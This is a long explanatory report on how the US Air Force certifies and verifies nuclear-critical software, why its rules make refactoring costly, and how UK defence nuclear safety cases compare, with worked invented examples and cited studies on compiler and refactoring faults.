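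This is a good argument for independence in general, and the history of Minuteman supports it, but it doesn't show that every part of NSCCA is worth its cost. In aviation, for example, the checker can often work for the same company as the programmer, as long as they are different people. The stronger reason for a separate organization is the assumption of malice, because a saboteur, or a manager protecting a schedule, may have influence over colleagues in the same company. That reason is strongest for software that can send or alter a Critical Signal, where NSCCA is the rule.

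A program office can reduce the cost without weakening the check by keeping the nuclear critical part of its software small and separate from the rest. The team can also save time by sending the Safety Center its results in stages, which the manual encourages.

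## How is a change approved, certified and installed?

Several offices have to agree before the Air Force can use changed software in nuclear operations. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), also known as DAFI 63-125, sets out the sequence. The Air Force last amended this instruction on March 17, 2026, partly to add an analysis tool for submitting and tracking certifications. The details of the Safety Center's part are in the surety instruction, DAFI 91-101. (The amended text still sends readers to AFI 91-103 for those details, although DAFI 91-101 replaced it in 2020.)

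### From proposal to installation

1. **Impact statement.** The program office writes a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the proposed change and assesses its effect on certification. The program manager approves the statement and sends it to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center.
2. **Decision on impact.** The center consults every office responsible for part of the certification, including the Safety Center and the command that will use the system. If none of them requires any action, the center sends a "no impact" letter and the process ends.
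3. **Certification Requirements Plan.** Otherwise, the center lists the tasks the program office must complete. The program office turns the list into a detailed plan, which all the responsible offices sign. The Safety Center approves the nuclear safety requirements, and the Nuclear Weapons Center approves the whole plan.
4. **Verification.** The Safety Center chooses the kind of verification, and the Verification Organization or the developer carries it out.
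5. **Nuclear Surety Evaluation.** The program office sends its evidence to the Safety Center and recommends certification, with or without restrictions. The Safety Center can ask for an independent evaluation of that evidence.
6. **Certification letter.** If the Safety Center is satisfied, it sends a Nuclear Safety Design Certification letter to the Nuclear Weapons Center.
7. **Listing.** When the other tasks in the plan are complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a summary letter, and the center's staff update the Master Nuclear Certification List.
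8. **Release and installation.** The program manager recommends release, the using command authorizes it, and units install the software by following a technical order, the Air Force's term for binding written instructions.

The Safety Center's letter is one of four parts of design certification. The Nuclear Weapons Center certifies that the equipment is compatible with the weapon, a technical order office approves the written procedures, and a senior Pentagon official approves the safety rules. Operational certification follows, in which the using command trains its people and inspects the first unit to receive the system. A small software change may not need all of these, so the plan lists the parts that apply.

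The Master Nuclear Certification List reflects this division. An item marked "Design" has passed design certification, but units may not yet use it in nuclear operations. An item marked "Nuclear" has met every requirement in its plan. The list is the sole authority on an item's status, and units must review changes to it at least monthly. The list is not public, and allied countries that host US weapons receive only an extract.

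The Nuclear Weapons Center manages this process, sustains many of the systems that go through it, and usually performs the independent evaluation in step 5. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires that the evaluating group within the center have no direct responsibility for designing, producing, maintaining or operating the item. This separation is weaker than what the Air Force requires between a developer and a Verification Organization, but the evaluating group reviews evidence that others have produced.

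The Safety Center can withdraw certification if analysis, testing or use shows that an item is not safe enough, and any Air Force agency can recommend withdrawal. If a later change would alter the item's certification status, the program office must return to step 1.

### What triggers each kind of verification?

The Department of the Air Force gives the Safety Center guidelines for choosing among the three kinds of verification. The main triggers are:

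| Verification | The software or the change to it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) | Initiates, validates or can wrongly alter a Critical Signal; shares a memory partition or programmable chip with software that can; or protects the weapon system without human involvement |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) | Carries targeting data within the aircraft or missile; supplies navigation data; relays Critical Signals using purpose-built code; tests critical parts before installation; or helps people protect the weapon system |
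| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Changes software outside the nuclear critical code that might still affect that code, or changes a component that only relays protected Critical Signals |

Moving software to a new processor or rebuilding it with different tools can also trigger verification, even if nobody has edited the code.

The Safety Center can require regression testing when several changes to uncertified components, taken together, could affect Critical Signals, even if the changes were spread over multiple releases. Without that rule, a program office could make a large change in small steps, none of which seemed important enough to test.

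### Three invented changes

Suppose a piece of maintenance equipment tests each switch reader before a technician installs it. The switch reader turns a crew member's consent into a prearm message. The tester rejects any reader that takes longer than 50 milliseconds to cancel a signal, and the program office wants to raise that limit to 60 milliseconds.

Software that checks a critical part before installation normally needs NSATE. The Air Force makes an exception if only the constants that set test limits change. The program office must still submit an impact statement, and should explain in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation why it omitted NSATE. Regression testing may also be necessary if the tester's program contains other safety-related tests.

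The exception makes sense for the code, because the tester compares two numbers in the same way as before. But somebody still has to show that 60 milliseconds is fast enough. If an engineer typed 600 by mistake, the unchanged code would pass switch readers that were too slow to make the weapon safe in time.

A new cockpit display shows whether the weapon is prearmed. It runs on its own processor and receives status messages that the weapon interface already sends, but it cannot send anything back.

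The display needs certification because a fault could make it harder for the crew to monitor the weapon. It does not need NSCCA, since it cannot affect a Critical Signal. The Safety Center would probably ask for regression testing of the connection between the display and the weapon interface, but the guidelines do not cover this case and the Safety Center could ask for more.

The answer would change if the weapon interface needed new code to produce the status messages, because that code would need NSCCA.

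A display that only receives data can still mislead people. The Air Force requires maintenance crews to treat any failure to properly display a loaded weapon's status as a critical fault and to isolate the weapon before looking for the cause.

The guidelines require NSCCA for an edit to a function that sends a Critical Signal, with no exception for short edits. For example, a programmer might change one line in the function that builds the prearm message so that the switch reader waits slightly longer for the switch's contacts to settle.

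The developer must also put the change through the same testing process as the original code. If the software is too old to meet current development standards, the developer may follow the standard that applied when it was first written. This avoids rewriting old software for one repair, but it may keep outdated working methods in use for decades.

If all three changes are in one release, the Safety Center can require NSCCA for the switch reader and regression testing for the display.

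### When a program cannot meet a requirement

A program office that cannot meet a software requirement, or is unsure whether it can, should seek a deviation. For example, if the software manual requires an operating system to have been on the market for five years and the best one available has been on it for four, the office might propose extra testing as a compensatory measure (a substitute that reduces the risk in another way).

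A deviation needs approval from the organization that set the requirement, which for the software criteria is the Safety Center. The command that operates the weapon system must also accept the operational risk. The acquisition official who oversees the program cannot accept that risk on the command's behalf, so the decision is not left to someone under pressure to deliver on time.

The Department of the Air Force requires no further risk management if a program fully complies with the design criteria. A program that relies on alternative measures needs a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines an event's likelihood with its severity. Likelihood ranges from one in ten to one in a trillion over the life of the system, and severity ranges from damage to a weapon to a full-scale nuclear detonation.

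The ordinary military risk scale stops at "high". The Air Force added "very high", "extreme" and "existential" for nuclear risks. The assessment must show that the alternative measures keep the overall risk at "high" or lower. But the instruction also has a procedure, presumably meant for exceptional cases, for accepting risks in the three added categories through the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

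The Air Force's chief of safety keeps a catalog of all deviations, and each major command reports on its own deviations every year. This tracking matters because a deviation that seemed minor when granted could become more serious after a later change to the same system.

### Releasing software before certification is complete

Many nuclear-capable aircraft also fly conventional missions, and their crews may need new software before its nuclear certification is finished. The Department of the Air Force allows a program to release an item early for conventional use only, or for training that leads to operational certification. The using command must authorize the release and can attach restrictions.

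Software released before its nuclear certification is not yet authorized for nuclear use. Suppose a squadron receives new radar software in March and the Air Force certifies it for nuclear operations in September. If the software is part of the certified nuclear configuration, an aircraft running the new version could fly only conventional missions until September. The squadron might have to keep some aircraft on the old version, so it needs accurate records of which version is installed on each.

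### Protecting the software on its way to the weapon system

Verification is of little use if someone can alter the software afterward, so the developer must protect critical software with encryption, a digital signature or a similar method when it travels by radio or over any connection outside the weapon system's immediate control. The Safety Center prefers encryption, and the National Security Agency should approve the method. If the protection is inadequate, any system that could modify the software in transit may also need NSCCA.

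The rule applies unless the weapon system stores the software in a form that cannot be corrupted and verifies it at every restart.

Developers can also deliver software on a disc or a portable drive. If the drive is rewritable, the developer must use encryption, a digital signature or a complex hash to reveal tampering. A hash is a short value calculated from the contents of a file. It reveals tampering only if the receiver has a trusted copy of the correct value, because anyone who can change the file can calculate a new hash to match. A digital signature is harder to forge because producing one requires a secret key.

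Write-once discs have stricter recording rules:

- The developer must use a new disc and record everything in one session.
- The developer must then finalize the disc, so that nobody can add to it.
- A different program from the one that wrote the disc must compare every bit with the original.
- Software that reads the disc must go through the operating system's ordinary file functions instead of reading the raw data directly.

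The third rule guards against a faulty recording program that would misread its own mistake as correct. The fourth is meant to prevent covert channels, in which someone hides data outside the visible files.

The program that loads critical software into the weapon system needs NSATE if the design does not use the protections for software in transit. Once loaded, the software must not start until the system has verified it.

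Maintenance crews may sometimes load software into an aircraft's control processors while nuclear weapons are aboard. They must follow approved procedures and finish before anyone turns on the power used to monitor the weapons.

### Two-person control

Some certified hardware and software items are also designated as critical components. Certifying the design shows that this type of component is acceptable, but a unit must also check that each hardware component works as certified before installing it.

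The two-person concept protects these components from a lone person who makes a mistake or intends harm. Both people must have passed a personnel reliability program, completed nuclear surety training and received authorization for the task. Each must also know enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. Two people who do not understand a software loading procedure would therefore not satisfy the rule, even if they watched each other.

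When no team is present, a unit can store the components in an approved vault or container, inside an alarmed area that nobody can open alone. It can instead use approved seals that reveal tampering. An improperly stored component loses its operational certification unless an investigation positively rules out tampering, and a lack of evidence that anyone touched the component is not enough.

Two-person control may begin when a component is produced, or later. It may not cover the programmer who writes the code, so protection against a malicious programmer depends more on NSCCA.

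### Who reviews the whole weapon system?

Certifying individual items does not show that the complete system is safe, because people, procedures and equipment can interact in unexpected ways. The Air Force's Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group therefore studies each weapon system as a whole. It checks the system against the four surety standards and proposes safety rules that restrict how units may operate it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve the rules before the system operates with real weapons.

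A new weapon system needs a study, and a significant change to the design or mission of an existing one may need one too. The one-line edit to the switch reader probably would not need one. The group also periodically reviews systems already in service, so it can consider many small changes together.

The group's members come from the Air Force staff, the major commands, the combatant commands, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Safety Center appoints the chair, so the office that certifies the design also leads the group that reviews the system. The outside members provide much of the group's independence.

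The clearest public rules on qualifications and dissent are in an older manual. The Department of Defense (1996) expected the Energy Department's member to contribute technical knowledge of the warhead. Advisers needed relevant technical knowledge or experience with the weapon system, but they had no formal voice and could not submit findings or minority opinions. The Defense Department encouraged but did not require advisers to complete its safety training, which suggests that full members had to.

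The study's record included minority opinions. The military department then wrote its own report, judging for itself whether the system met the safety standards, and enclosed the group's report. A senior reader could therefore see where the group disagreed internally or with the department. But an adviser, even if they were the only software expert present, would have needed to persuade a member to take up an objection.

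The current manual is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in May 2021. It replaced the 1996 manual, so details from that version may no longer apply. The military departments must still conduct safety studies. Each department must also report every July on unfinished corrective actions from earlier studies, which makes accepted recommendations harder to forget.

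### The Navy and the warhead agency

The Navy has to meet the same Pentagon requirements for its Trident missiles. It must certify software that affects nuclear surety and keep a list of certified equipment and software. According to a Department of Energy order, the head of each military department convenes a separate safety group, whose chair the department chooses. The Navy's process therefore has the same main parts as the Air Force's. But the Pentagon manual lets each department set its own certification standards, so the Navy does not have to use the Air Force's three kinds of verification.

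For warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) approves a Major Assembly Release, a statement prepared by Sandia National Laboratories that a weapon is ready for military use for specified purposes from a certain date. The release lists any exceptions and limits, and describes the weapon's physical and functional characteristics. For aircraft, it includes a drawing that records how far the weapon and the aircraft are compatible.

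This release serves a similar purpose to the Air Force's summary letter, but it covers the whole weapon, including any software in it. The Nuclear Weapons Center must tell NNSA about any change to an aircraft or missile that might affect the release.

### How long does certification take?

The published deadlines set only minimum lead times. The program office must submit the impact statement at least 45 days before it asks companies to bid on the work, or an equivalent milestone. If the system does not need a safety study, the Nuclear Surety Evaluation is due at least 60 days before the certification is needed, and any independent evaluation at least 20 days before. If both arrive on the last permitted day, the evaluators have 40 days to work and the Safety Center has 20 to decide. If the system does need a study, the Nuclear Surety Evaluation is due at least 120 days before the study begins.

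The work between these deadlines takes much longer for a new weapon system. In October 2021, the Air Force announced that two F-35A fighters had dropped unarmed test versions of the B61-12 nuclear bomb, which completed the flight tests for the aircraft's initial nuclear certification. The certification followed on October 12, 2023. The F-35 program office disclosed it in March 2024 and described it as the result of more than ten years of work. The United States had promised its NATO allies that the process would be finished by January 2024, so the certification came a few months early.

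The F-35A certification covered an entire aircraft and its compatibility with a new bomb, so a software update to an already certified aircraft should take less time to certify. How much less depends largely on whether the update affects nuclear critical code, because if it does, the program has to wait for an NSCCA.

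## Why is refactoring restricted?

Refactoring means restructuring source code without intending to change what the program does, such as by splitting a long function in two or merging two copies of the same calculation. It is routine in ordinary software because tidy code is easier to understand and change. No published Air Force rule appears to ban refactoring by name. But the software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, makes it laborious for any software that can affect a Critical Signal, because refactoring must follow the same rules as other edits.

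### How the rules add up

The Air Force certifies one exact configuration of the software, and only certified configurations may go into operational use. The Department of the Air Force suggests comparing the program going into the weapon system bit for bit with the certified one to show that they are the same. Renaming a variable might not change the machine code, but most restructuring does, and the refactored program would then fail the comparison even if it behaved identically.

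The consequences depend on how far the change goes.

| Change to nuclear critical software | What it normally leads to |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding it from the same source code | Regression testing, with evidence that the result is identical to the certified program |
| Rebuilding it with a changed tool chain, or moving it to a different processor | Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), focused on the effects of the new tools or processor |
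| Restructuring its source code | NSCCA, extended to every component that interfaces with the modified software |
| Rewriting it in another language | Prior approval from the Safety Center, then NSCCA |

A developer may have to rebuild nuclear critical software only because another program in the same build has changed. One way to show that the critical part is unchanged is to compare the intermediate files that the build produces. The same applies when a developer rebuilds other software that interacts with the nuclear critical code.

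A changed tool chain gets closer attention because two compilers can translate the same source code differently without either being wrong. For example, after sending a prearm signal, software must overwrite the memory that held it. Many compilers delete instructions whose results the program never uses, and this overwrite can look like one. A newer compiler might therefore remove an overwrite that an older one kept, even though the source code hasn't changed.

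Developers cannot always keep their old tools. A vendor may stop selling a compiler, or the Safety Center may disqualify one because of threat information. The developer then has to acquire a replacement without revealing its purpose, such as through a "blind buy", so that nobody can plant malicious code in the copy meant for a nuclear weapon program.

Modified software must stay in its original language unless the Safety Center agrees beforehand to a different one. This restricts the most ambitious kind of refactoring, a complete rewrite in a newer language, including translation by an AI tool. The same rule covers the languages used to describe programmable chips.

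An NSCCA of modified software must cover every component that interfaces with it, so a small edit can require a large analysis. For new software, the team needs to look at neighboring programs only if it sees a possible effect on safety. If the invented aircraft's switch reader exchanged data with four other components, tidying one function in it would require the team to analyze all five. Moving a function from the switch reader into one of those four would modify both, so the team would also have to analyze every component that interfaces with the second.

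A program office also cannot get approval for the refactored function alone and install it later. It must submit a complete release, which the Safety Center may reject if it has known defects. The Air Force warns that a partial release does not shorten the schedule.

A change to the companion hardware manual included a similar rule for some ordinary support equipment. The U.S. Air Force counted this equipment as certified only in its "original, unmodified condition" and required the Safety Center to approve modifications that could affect its software.

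Some refactoring is welcome, though. Developers should remove obsolete code that nobody can test, and functions that initiate a Critical Signal must have no other purpose. An old program might need restructuring to meet those criteria.

### What restructuring throws away

Much of the evidence behind a certificate describes the structure of one particular program. Suppose the switch reader checks the crew's switch in two places before it builds a prearm message, and a programmer replaces both checks with one shared function. The program should behave as before, but much of the evidence no longer matches its structure.

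When refactoring replaces old checks with a new function, engineers have to redo the requirement traces that led to those checks. The coverage results are out of date because no test has run the statements in the new function. The NSCCA team argued that the software cannot create a message without consent, but that argument lists paths that no longer exist.

Timing evidence is just as easy to lose. For software that cancels Critical Signals, the Air Force accepts rate monotonic analysis as evidence that it meets its deadlines. This method applies when the task that repeats most often has the highest priority. Engineers add up the share of the processor's time that each task needs. With three independent tasks, all of them will meet their deadlines if the total is no more than:

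3 × (2<sup>1/3</sup> − 1) ≈ 0.78.

Suppose the tasks need 2 milliseconds in every 10, 6 in every 20 and 10 in every 40. The total is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the program passes the simple test. The shared function then adds half a millisecond to each run of the most frequent task. This raises the total to 0.80, and the test can no longer guarantee that the program is fast enough. It still is, since the slowest task finishes within 29.5 milliseconds of its 40, but an engineer has to show this with a longer calculation, and an independent team has to check it.

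Adding a new function would also invalidate evidence, but it would give the weapon system something it needed, whereas refactoring only makes later work easier. A mathematical proof that the old and new programs behave the same way could replace some of the lost evidence, but the manual does not list such a proof as grounds for skipping a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

The tidied program may also behave differently from the original. Electrical contacts can bounce for a few milliseconds when a switch moves, so the original programmer might have read the switch, waited, and read it again, accepting consent only if both readings agreed. A later programmer may mistake the second reading for an accidental duplicate and remove it. The program would behave the same in any test with a clean signal, but it could now register a brief electrical disturbance as consent.

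### How often do refactoring and compilers introduce faults?

No public figures seem to exist for nuclear command software, so the evidence comes from ordinary programs.

Bavota and colleagues (2012), in *When Does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, examined 15,008 refactoring operations of 52 kinds in three Java programs. They traced later bug fixes back to the edits that had probably caused the bugs. Some kinds of refactoring were unlikely to do harm, but others, especially those that moved code up or down a class hierarchy, led to faults very frequently. The method cannot fully separate refactoring from other edits made at the same time, so some of the faults attributed to refactoring probably had other causes. C programs have no class hierarchies, so the riskiest kinds of refactoring would not arise in much of the older weapon software.

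Some evidence does favor planned refactoring by specialists. Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012), in *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, studied a Microsoft team that spent years restructuring Windows. The parts of Windows 7 that the team refactored had significantly fewer defects after release and fewer dependencies on other parts. This is weaker evidence for refactoring a weapon system, because Microsoft can fix a mistake with an update, whereas the Air Force would have to go through certification again.

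Compilers add a separate risk. In C, a programmer marks a variable as "volatile" if something outside the program, such as a crew member's switch, can change it. The compiler must then preserve every read of that variable, even one that looks redundant. Eide and Regehr (2008), in *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It*, tested 13 production-quality C compilers and found that all of them sometimes got this wrong. When a compiler mistranslated one of their random test programs, a simple rewrite of the source code made the fault disappear in 96 percent of cases.

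That last result matters for refactoring because the rewrite avoided a compiler fault without changing what the source code meant. Another edit that looks just as harmless can therefore trigger a fault. A reviewer who read only the source code would see nothing wrong in either case.

Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, extended this kind of testing to the whole language. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Neither study measured how often a compiler mistranslates a typical program. That rate must be far lower than in these tests, because the researchers generated strange programs to expose bugs. Compiler developers have since fixed many of these bugs.

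The studies support rechecking a refactored program, down to its machine code. They do not show that refactoring usually makes software worse, and justifying a ban would require evidence that it does.

### Continuous delivery and the one-way exception

Programmers normally limit the risks of refactoring by working in small steps. They make one change, run automatic tests, release the result and quickly repair anything that breaks. Continuous delivery relies on this routine, but the Air Force bans continuous delivery for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent check. The ban also covers navigation and targeting software that may not be nuclear critical, because it applies to everything that needs either of the two independent checks.

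The ban makes it less practical to release small refactorings separately. If an NSCCA took three months (an invented figure), verifying 20 of them one after another would take five years. A program office would put all 20 into one larger release, which is harder to review.

There is an exception for software outside the nuclear critical code. A program office can update such software freely if it designs the weapon system so that the updates cannot affect Critical Signals:

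- The nuclear critical software runs on a separate processor, or in memory that the operating system strictly protects.
- It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- It sends out status information on its own schedule, never in response to a request.
- The information travels over a connection that physically works in one direction only.
- Critical Signals that leave the nuclear critical software's immediate control are encrypted, and the frequently updated software cannot decrypt them.

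The hypothetical aircraft's new cockpit display could fit this design, and its developers could then refactor it every week. But they could not connect it to the aircraft's shared data bus. The Air Force does not count a bus with a controller as one-way, because a change in the outside software could alter how the connection behaves. The display could not even request the latest status, because the nuclear critical software would have to process the request.

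The system's first release must still go through the normal certification process. An independent team reviews the design and the release process to make sure an update cannot change the nuclear critical software or place unknown code in its memory. After that, automatic regression tests must run on every release. If the tests take too long, the program office should add computers or people rather than cut tests.

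If the Safety Center and the independent team agree that the design qualifies, the Safety Center should let the program office make regular updates without certifying each one. The Safety Center can still order a new independent check of the nuclear critical software after enough changes have accumulated outside that software, even if nobody has edited the critical code.

This is a sensible compromise, but it helps only with software that the weapon needs no data from. Navigation software, for instance, has to send data to the weapon.

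### The floppy disks

The best-known example of old technology in nuclear command and control is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which sends and receives emergency action messages. WGBH's *U.S. nuclear system relies on outdated technology such as floppy disks* (2016) summarized a GAO report on it. The system ran on an IBM Series/1, introduced in 1976, and spare parts were hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman said it remained in use because "it still works".

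The Pentagon planned to replace the floppy drives by the end of 2017. Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* in October 2019 that the Air Force had finished the job that June, about 18 months late. The new storage was solid-state, with no moving parts. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *Update complete* said it had greatly improved message storage and operators' response times.

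The Air Force kept the Series/1 computer itself. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* noted that the machine would probably remain for a while, although the Air Force was looking for a replacement. Engineers can sometimes replace a worn-out part without changing the programs around it, provided the new part interacts with them as the old one did. The published accounts do not show whether the Air Force did this when it replaced the floppy disks or had to change the software too.

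Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran SACCS, called the system old and very good. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said in remarks that The Washington Times (2019) repeated. An IP address identifies a computer on the internet and similar networks, so most remote attacks can't reach a machine without one. But current surety standards also cover tampering through hardware, firmware and interfaces, which a system's age does not prevent. Isolation also depends on how a system is connected, so the Air Force could isolate a new computer in the same way.

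### Minuteman III and Sentinel

The strongest argument against leaving old software alone is that the hardware it runs on will not last. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III missile in 1970 and planned to use it for 10 years. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) warns that the missile may have to serve through 2050, 14 years longer than previously planned, because its replacement, Sentinel, is late.

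GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that the Minuteman program office considers operation until 2050 feasible and told auditors that the missile itself was performing well. Air Force officials were less sure about the ground electronics, where components such as resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels. Some subsystems would need an overhaul. In 2020 the Secretary of Defense allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer flight tests a year to conserve scarce parts.

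These public findings concern hardware. The Defense Department had the specific risks removed because they are classified, so an outsider cannot tell whether the missile's code is also a problem. But once a processor model is no longer made, worn-out units eventually have to be replaced with a different model, and moving nuclear critical software to it requires an NSCCA. Freezing the code therefore only postpones this work until parts run short.

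The people who understood the code may since have left. The Defense Department named an "atrophied" missile industry as one root cause of Sentinel's rising costs, and officials told GAO that a missile maintainer needs about six years of training. This is only indirect evidence about software, since maintainers are not programmers. Still, a programmer who has never been allowed to change a program is unlikely to know it well.

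GAO recommended that the Air Force write a plan to manage the risks of the transition, including the risks of keeping Minuteman III in service. GAO reported that, as of August 2025, the Air Force had started the plan and hoped to finish it in 2026.

Sentinel avoids the problem of old code, but in February 2026 GAO found that development of its new software was slower than expected. The Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design or the metrics for tracking progress, and they were replanning the delivery schedule. GAO's annual review that summer still found significant cost, schedule and design challenges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026).

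Other parts of the program have moved faster. GAO had given March 2028 for the first flight, but Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reported that it should now happen in 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*, a public statement on the restructured program, promises an initial capability in the early 2030s. By December 5, 2026, the Pentagon was close to approving the program's return to full development, according to Wolfe (2026), in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*. (This "re-certification" is a decision about managing and funding the program. It has nothing to do with nuclear safety certification.)

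Sentinel's unfinished design is bad for the schedule, but restructuring the software before the U.S. Air Force certifies it discards far less evidence than doing so afterward. Separating the nuclear critical code from everything else would therefore require the least rework now. The Air Force says it is designing Sentinel's new architecture to be adaptable, and a program office that makes this separation early benefits from the one-way exception.

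### Is it safer to leave the code alone?

The case for leaving software unchanged is strongest when the code is small, isolated and rarely needs to change. If an old program has passed an NSCCA, there is already evidence that it is safe, and its operators know how it behaves. Refactoring would make the code easier to read, but the new version would have neither that evidence nor a record of use.

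Security fixes are harder to reconcile with this view. The software manual has no separate, faster route for urgent repairs to nuclear critical code. A programmer might correct a dangerous flaw in an afternoon, but the weapon system would keep running the flawed version until the independent team and the Safety Center had finished their work. Isolation and temporary restrictions on how units use the system make the wait less risky. But tangled code makes it longer, because the team needs more time to work out what the repair might affect.

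Whether refactoring is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how often the code will change. As an invented example, suppose each change to a tangled program takes ten months to verify, and refactoring would cut that to six. The refactoring takes 12 months, two for programming and ten for verification, and saves four months on each later change, so it breaks even at the third. If the program changes once every five years, a team that refactored it in 2026 would have saved eight of those 12 months by 2036, when Minuteman III was supposed to retire, and 16 months by 2050. Decisions against refactoring that made sense for a missile near retirement may not suit one with a quarter of a century left.

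Refactoring costs less if the program office already has to pay for an independent check, for instance because it is moving the software to a new processor, since the refactoring then widens that check instead of requiring a new one. But if the new version misbehaves, engineers will find it harder to tell whether the processor or the refactoring caused the fault. They can reduce that problem by moving the old code first, testing it on the new processor, and only then refactoring it. Both changes can still go into the same certified release.

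## Is there a safety case for this software, and how strong can the evidence be?

The United Kingdom requires a safety case for the nuclear weapon itself, which presumably covers the software inside it, but the government does not publish it. The US Air Force has no published requirement for a document called a safety case, but it sets detailed criteria and asks for a file showing that the software meets them. In both cases, the central requirement is that something never happens, and testing alone cannot establish that.

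### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument usually splits a large claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one directly.

Take the claim "this software never sends a launch signal without authorization", made about an invented launch computer. The authors first have to define their terms. Here, authorization means a valid code plus commands from the crew, and the claim covers one version of the program on one type of processor. Five smaller claims could then support it:

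| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one function can build the launch signal | Search of the source code and machine code | Another function calculates the same pattern in a way the search missed |
| That function runs only after the software has verified the code and the commands | Analysis of every path; tests with missing and wrong codes | Something changes the result between the check and its use |
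| No other program can alter the function's memory | Partition settings; tests that attempt forbidden writes | A device writes to memory without going through the processor's checks |
| Flipped bits cannot turn another command into the launch signal | Calculation of the Hamming distances | One fault changes many bits at once |
| The installed program is the one the team examined | Bit-for-bit comparison | The reference copy was wrong |

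The argument is that if all five claims are true, the software has no remaining way to send an unauthorized signal. A reviewer should challenge that inference first, because no test result supports it. For example, a program that correctly received one authorization might send the signal twice, the second time after the crew had withdrawn consent. None of the five claims rules this out, so the safety case needs a sixth claim that does.

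### What the US file argues, and what it leaves out

The Nuclear Surety Evaluation contains much of the evidence that a safety case would use, including the Critical Signal analysis and a summary of the independent verification. It also draws on a chain of reasoning, since the verification team has to trace each test back to a requirement. The Department of the Air Force continues the chain upward with five general guidelines, each of which traces to requirements in its manual:

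- The software sends Critical Signals only with proper authorization.
- Safing Commands get through every time.
- The software responds safely to faults.
- It keeps track of the weapon system's state and permits only allowed changes of state.
- Test and support equipment must not damage critical components, expose the weapon to abnormal conditions or generate unauthorized signals.

The manual describes its criteria as the minimum for complying with the four surety standards but doesn't argue that they are enough. A program office can show that its code contains no global variables without explaining how that helps prevent an unauthorized launch. The missing explanation matters little for conventional designs, which the criteria were written for, but an unusual design might meet every criterion and still have a hazard that none of them addresses.

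There are good reasons to leave the argument out of each file. The Safety Center's specialists can work out once what software needs to be safe, and reviewers can probably check specific rules more consistently than they can judge an original argument from every program office. Cross-Check Analysis also looks for dangerous behavior that the rules don't cover.

Other US analyses start from the accident instead of the rules. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual that the department has since replaced, described two. An unauthorized launch analysis examined how people might deliberately launch or release a weapon before an order. An inadvertent launch analysis typically used a fault tree, which works backward from an accidental launch to the combinations of errors and failures that could cause it. The department expected safety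 assessments to cover software failures too, but neither launch analysis had to produce a number.

### What the United Kingdom requires

The British rules for the weapon program were in the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *JSP 538* (2014), a Joint Service Publication. The regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, has withdrawn it, and its successor is *Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), last amended in March 2024.

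The regulator authorizes office-holders to carry out nuclear activities and attaches 36 conditions modeled on those for civil nuclear sites, plus a few extra ones for defense. The office-holder responsible for the warhead's design must produce a safety case for the weapon, its components and its support equipment. Nobody may put any of these into service until the responsible office-holder's organization has considered the safety case, including the effects of every modification since design began. Office-holders must grade later modifications by their importance to safety, and the regulator can require its consent before work moves to the next stage.

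Each office-holder must also consult a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the operations concerned. An office-holder who intends to reject the committee's advice must notify the regulator and give reasons. This brings disagreements to the regulator more directly than the older US rules did for advisers on safety studies.

None of the conditions is specifically about software. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator defines a safety case as all of the documentation that demonstrates safety, so it should include evidence about software wherever software affects the weapon's safety. The regulations cover nuclear weapons and naval reactors, but do not obviously extend to the network that carries orders to the submarines. The public US rules are limited in much the same way.

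Britain's submarines carry Trident missiles bought from the United States. The regulator may assess the safety claims, arguments and evidence for equipment supplied under agreements between the two countries, and British office-holders must understand any limits on its use. The regulations do not specify how much of the underlying evidence the United States provides.

Two Defence Standards contain more detailed requirements, which bind a contractor when its contract invokes them. Public sources do not establish which nuclear contracts invoke them. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), or Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to trace each safety requirement to its source and record evidence that they have met it. The contractor chooses the methods and justifies them in the safety case. If nobody can trace a requirement into software trained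 by machine learning, the standard requires the contractor to offer another argument that the software meets it. Under the Air Force manual, the same gap in traceability would probably need a deviation.

The companion standard for software, Def Stan 00-055, has had a less steady history. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), the ministry declared it obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-056 to provide the guidance instead. Several attempts to write that guidance failed, and suppliers went on downloading the obsolete standard, so the ministry decided to reissue it. The current first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). (A programmable element is software or a programmable chip.)

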